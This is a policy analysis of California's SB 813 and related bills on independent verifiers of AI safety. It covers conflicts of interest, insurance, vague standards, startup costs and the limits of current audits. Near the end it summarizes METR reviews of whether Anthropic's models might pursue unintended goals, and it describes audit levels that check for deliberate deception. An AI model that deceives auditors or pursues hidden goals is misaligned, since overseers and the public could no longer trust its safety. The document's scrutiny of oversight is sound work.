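| Who checks? | The attorney general, under new conflict-of-interest rules | The Government Operations Agency, which receives yearly reports of relevant changes in funding | The Commerce Department, with a yearly review by Congress's audit office |

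California changed its requirement from independence of the industry to independence of the company being assessed, so a verifier funded by one AI lab could apply to assess that lab's competitors. The agency might refuse, since it must consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgment, but the statute does not contain the ban on seed money from labs that Freedman wanted. It also doesn't require the agency to check that a verifier can afford to lose clients. The companion law, AB 1405, adds a few protections. According to CalMatters's summary, one bars registered auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while auditing it.

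The FRONTIER Act forbids payment that depends on results, but only for a separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. For IVOs, it calls for rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and brings back the self-audit that the Senate committee's staff had criticized in California. The Act has two better features. An IVO must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't press for changes before officials see it. The government can also order a further assessment to check an IVO's findings, much as the technicians in Gujarat checked the auditors' readings.

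The bodies that oversee verifiers can be captured too. Under the June 2026 draft of SB 813, the governor would have appointed five of the seven members of the new standards commission, including two from AI businesses. Encode, an AI safety group, asked that the Legislature appoint a meaningful share of the members so that no branch of government had too much influence. According to the Assembly committee's staff, McNerney agreed to give the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each. The final law does not include the commission.

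### Making someone pay for a bad certificate

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, would rather have insurers do the checking. Its essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that IVOs chosen and paid by developers have the wrong incentives, and that developers should have to carry liability insurance instead. A developer would presumably choose and pay its insurer too, but an insurer that underestimates the danger loses its own money when claims arrive. The essay describes SB 813 as having failed, so LawAI evidently published it before the bill passed.

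An insurer may also care about harms that no single customer has much reason to prevent. LawAI gives the example of making a house fire-resistant, which protects the neighbors as well as the owner. A company that insures the whole street takes into account the benefit to the neighbors, which the owner ignores.

Freedman replied on the podcast that insurers "absolutely do not know how to price risk here," and that they would need competent verifiers to tell them. He also doubted that insurers would worry about the worst catastrophes, since they might not expect to be around to pay. Hadfield added that insurers respond only to harms that courts or regulators make companies pay for, and that nobody had given insurers the authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. But she thought insurance could work alongside verification.

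Freedman is probably right that insurers need verifiers, but this doesn't settle who should hire them. As the host pointed out, insurers could pay the same experts to assess their customers. An insurer that wants to avoid large claims has good reason to hire a strict verifier, who would then no longer lose work by refusing to pass a dangerous system. Fathom already counts access to insurance among the rewards for certification, and it could accept this arrangement and keep most of its plan.

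Catastrophe bonds partly address the worry that an insurer might be unable to pay. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a scheme in which investors put up money in advance and the developer pays them a regular return for taking the risk. A separate legal entity holds the money as collateral in case a defined disaster occurs, and regulators could require developers to arrange a minimum amount of cover.

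Verifiers could also post a bond from their own capital and forfeit it if a system they had wrongly certified did serious harm. This would work better for common accidents than for rare disasters. Suppose the invented verifier can keep a $2 million client by passing a doubtful system. If that system has an even chance of causing a serious accident within the year, a bond of just over $4 million would make passing it unprofitable on average. If the chance is 1%, the bond has to exceed $200 million, 20 times the verifier's annual income. Few organizations could post that much, and a nonprofit almost certainly couldn't.

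The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would make licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The only exception is for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A small verifier might well refuse the work if one mistake could bring claims for billions of dollars, and an IVO could still lose its license for bad work. But Hadfield named immunity from liability as one of two causes of the rating agencies' failure. Fathom nevertheless welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework yet.

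## Whether the standards and the bodies that set them would be adequate

A verifier with no financial reason to please its clients could still issue worthless certificates. The law might be too vague about what to check, the officials who license the verifier might not know good methods from bad ones, or the best available tests might miss the danger. Industry groups raised the first two problems against SB 813, and consumer groups agreed about the first. The evidence for the third comes mostly from people who test AI systems.

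### Vague criteria

The March 2025 text of SB 813 told the attorney general to decide whether an applicant's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk." According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, the California Chamber of Commerce wanted objective criteria instead of that phrase. The Chamber also asked what the bill meant by "heightened care," "significant harm" and an "incident report." CITED, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity disagreed with the Chamber on most other points, but they also said the bill gave the attorney general too little direction. They wanted clear, enforceable definitions before legislators delegated such decisions to private bodies.

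Some vagueness is unavoidable. "Reasonable care" is vague too, and courts have applied it for well over a century. Hadfield said on The Cognitive Revolution that government could set a qualitative target and let experts judge whether a company had met it. Fathom's plan deliberately leaves technical details to verifiers because those details go out of date.

But Fathom's plan gives government the job of deciding how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two applicants want to certify chatbots for teenagers. One would pass a chatbot that gave a dangerous answer in 1 of every 100 test conversations about suicide, and the other would allow only 1 in 10,000. The bill contained no figure or comparison to help the attorney general decide which rate was acceptable. If the attorney general had approved both applicants, developers could have chosen the easier test.

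The April 2025 amendments required the attorney general to write baseline requirements for these plans after hearing from interested groups. This would have prevented applicants from setting the minimum themselves, but the attorney general still had no guidance on where to set it.

In 2026 the Chamber asked whether the proposed state commission's standards would be advisory or binding in practice. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow California's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public notice and comment, according to staff of the Assembly privacy committee. The enacted law doesn't mention the Act. Since the Act normally covers an agency's general rules unless a statute exempts them, it probably applies to the criteria for choosing IVOs.

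### Whether government could judge the verifiers

The Chamber thought that a body with technical expertise should approve verifiers, and that the attorney general's office lacked that expertise. The Senate committee's staff reported that several groups also doubted that the office had the resources.

When the host of The Cognitive Revolution suggested that SB 813 placed a lot of trust in the attorney general, Freedman largely agreed and said the bill should probably move toward "a commission structure" with its own expertise. Hadfield added that the system would be only as good as the government's ability to oversee verifiers. She expected that overseeing driverless cars would take different knowledge from overseeing AI companions or bioweapons risk.

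Fathom wants private verifiers partly because government lacks technical capacity. But officials who can't evaluate an AI system may also struggle to evaluate a verifier's method of testing it. Hadfield's answer is to judge verifiers by results, but rare disasters such as a bioweapons attack would provide few results to judge, so someone in government would have to understand the tests.

According to a Senate floor analysis, the January 2026 draft required the Government Operations Agency to set up a commission. By June, the bill set the commission's size at seven members. The Chamber objected that no seven people could know enough to evaluate standards for health care, finance, transportation, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI.

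That objection is somewhat unfair. The June draft required the commission to study existing standards, take proposals from independent experts and convene working groups, so the members would not have had to write everything themselves. The choice of members was a bigger weakness. Only one seat was for an academic who had researched AI safety, and two others were for the attorney general and the president of the state accountancy board, or their designees. The Assembly committee's staff suggested giving the commission more staff or letting working groups draft the standards.

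The final law has no commission, so the doubts about capacity now apply to the Government Operations Agency. The text on GovBuddy contains no appropriation and no power to charge fees, although the April 2025 amendments would have let the attorney general charge them. The state budget could still pay for experts, but the law doesn't guarantee the agency any.

### Existing standards bodies and a seat for industry

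TechNet wanted California to rely on established standard-setters, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and ANSI, its US member. It noted that the state's air quality and motor vehicle agencies had done so successfully. The Chamber praised such bodies for bringing together thousands of experts over many years.

AI standards could take many years to develop, which is a long time to wait. ISO already has a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers how an organization runs its AI work, and meeting it does not show that a particular product is safe. Hadfield also pointed out that companies fund standards bodies and supply many of their participants.

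California could use existing standards and private verifiers together. Hadfield gave the example of medical devices, where five countries share a list of approved auditors. Canada uses an ISO standard for quality control and the United States uses its own, but a manufacturer needs only one audit.

TechNet and the Chamber also objected that the 2025 bill excluded industry from MROs. TechNet feared an "overly academic" approach that stressed public disclosures and neglected companies' internal testing. The three consumer and child-safety groups wanted MROs to be more independent of industry and asked for a clearer rule defining that independence.

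Engineers at AI companies know things about their systems that outsiders don't, but they can explain how a safeguard fails without helping to decide how much failure is acceptable. The enacted law attempts something similar by putting engineers from competing companies in the working groups but leaving the decisions to the agency. Competitors may correct one another's self-serving claims, though probably not when a weaker standard would suit all of them. The law reserves no places in the working groups for consumer advocates, whom the agency need only consult "as appropriate."

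### Conflicting state standards

In 2026 TechNet added that Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own versions of the scheme, and that companies could face several technically incompatible sets of "best practices". Fathom has itself warned that a patchwork of state AI laws could be fatal to small developers. Freedman answered that tort law is similar enough across the country for proof of care in one state to help in another, so the same verifiers could work nationally.

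TechNet's worry about conflicting standards is reasonable but premature. Connecticut's pilot has not begun, Ohio's bill has not passed and California has no criteria yet, so nobody can point to two standards that conflict. A company could also ignore a voluntary program it disliked, unless courts came to expect an audit.

The danger also depends on what each state specifies. Fathom explains that in Connecticut, the state sets safety goals and verifiers develop the technical criteria. If two states set different limits on dangerous answers, a company can satisfy both by meeting the stricter one, but it cannot comply with both if one requires it to keep every conversation for inspection and the other requires it to delete them. California's law reduces the problem a little by directing the agency to accept, where practicable, audits done for substantially similar requirements.

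### The cost for small companies

Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), worried that only large companies could afford certification. In Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, he praised SB 813 for confronting tort liability and said his firm was still studying the bill. But he did not accept that certification was voluntary just because the bill didn't require it. If protection from lawsuits were valuable and startups couldn't afford it, he argued, large companies would buy it and small ones would bear the legal risk.

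Audit prices give his argument some support. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that even a basic audit of one of the most capable AI systems would cost $300,000 to $600,000. That is at least 15% of annual revenue for a startup that brings in $2 million a year, but less than 0.01% for a company that brings in $10 billion.

When the host raised Perault's objection, Freedman proposed a "specialty lane" with lighter requirements for small, lower-risk products. He said ten developers building a limited application should not have to prove as much as a company about to install its software in 10,000 vehicles. He also argued that certification could help startups, since a small company with a new banking product currently has no good way to convince a bank that its product is safe. Hadfield expected verifiers to offer cheaper services for small clients,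 much as carmakers sell cheaper cars.

Freedman's lane would help most startups, which build applications on other companies' models. It would not help the ones Perault was most concerned about. He wants startups to be able to build the most advanced models themselves, and those models can be dangerous even when a small company builds them. A lighter test for these models would defeat the purpose of certification, but a full test would impose the costs Perault fears.

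The 2025 bill didn't require a less demanding track for startups, and neither does the enacted law, though the bill let verifiers tailor their plans to one part of the market. But because the law offers no liability shield, a startup that can't afford an audit now misses out on much less.

### What AI audits can establish today

Brundage's coauthors include Ball and Fathom's Bri Treece, and his institute, AVERI, receives funding from Fathom. They argue for private auditing under public oversight and do not criticize Fathom, but they openly acknowledge that auditors have a long way to go. They describe four levels of confidence that an audit could provide, with very uncertain cost estimates.

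| Level | What the auditor does | Estimated cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months and largely trusts what the company reports | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible already |
| 2. Moderate | Spends months reviewing records, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's tests | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
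| 3. High | Monitors the company for years, with access to all its models and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
| 4. Very high | Checks continuously for deliberate deception, including secret training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. They usually tested a model only once, although developers often change their systems afterward. Loosening a filter or connecting the model to a new tool, for example, could make the results outdated. Evaluators also paid little attention to how companies made safety decisions. The paper argues that auditors should assess the whole company, because a public chatbot's safe behavior reveals little about a riskier model that staff use internally.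 The April 2025 amendments to SB 813 instead specified that verifiers would certify particular models and applications, not companies.

A certificate can also make a limited result look stronger than it is. In the paper's example of an honest finding from the lowest level, a three-week test found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A customer who sees a seal of approval may assume the auditor found the system safe.

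METR's reviews of Anthropic, which also concern auditing and do not discuss Fathom's proposals, show the same difficulty in practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on an internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

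METR had much more access for its next review, but the result was still unclear. This time the risk in question was a catastrophe from AI speeding up AI research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low in July. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. A verifier that had to pass or fail the models on that threshold would have had no clear answer. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions covered most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check METR's judgment.

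These criticisms concern the most advanced models and the worst risks. Auditors can do much better with driverless cars and other products whose accidents are easy to count. Freedman wanted a voluntary scheme to start with harms that government could define, and accepted that some harms might need a different solution. Fathom acknowledged in June 2026 that agreeing on the need for independent verification was easier than deciding what it should look like.

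### Why safety groups supported the bill

The Alliance for Secure AI, which backed the 2026 version of SB 813, argued that the lack of standards was a reason to pass it. It wrote that there were no consistent requirements for testing advanced AI and "no reliable standards for who is qualified" to do it. It liked the bill's plans for a standing commission that could keep updating its standards and for a higher tier in which developers could show that they had exceeded the minimum.

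In a letter opposing AB 1405, the companion bill on auditors, the Chamber, TechNet and two other industry associations had similarly called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent." They wanted auditors to have recognized credentials, professional standards and legal accountability before anyone relied on their reports.

Several California bills, including SB 53 on the most advanced models and SB 243 on companion chatbots, initially required independent audits. Those two became law without that requirement. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee concluded from the industry letter that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could audit, against what standards and with what accountability. If so, a law creating such rules could make compulsory audits easier to pass later. The trade associations' opposition to SB 813 suggests they would find other reasons to object, although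 TechNet could reply that it had already proposed using ISO and ANSI.

Illinois's law requires annual audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," even though AI auditing has few of either yet. The requirement creates paid work for auditors, who may learn faster by doing it, but early audits may be poor. California's approach is safer if the agency keeps raising its requirements as tests improve. Otherwise, the state could end up approving methods that were only the best available in 2027.

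### Who will set the standards in California

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says the working groups' tasks include identifying AI safety standards. But the law's text on GovBuddy doesn't require the state to write or approve a safety standard for AI products. Each IVO applicant must propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant qualifies. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the agency has until January 1, 2028, to publish its criteria for IVOs.

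The agency must "identify and consider" existing standards when it writes the criteria, and must review the criteria regularly. The law doesn't specify how good a standard must be for the agency to identify it. This matters because an audit that followed an identified standard counts as relevant evidence in court.

There is no deadline for designating the first IVO, or for the agency's report to the Legislature on the working groups' findings. An IVO's first annual report, which includes a summary of its standards and methods, is due no sooner than a year after its designation. If the agency uses all the time allowed to publish the criteria, no summary will appear before 2029. IVOs may redact the summaries to protect trade secrets or security.
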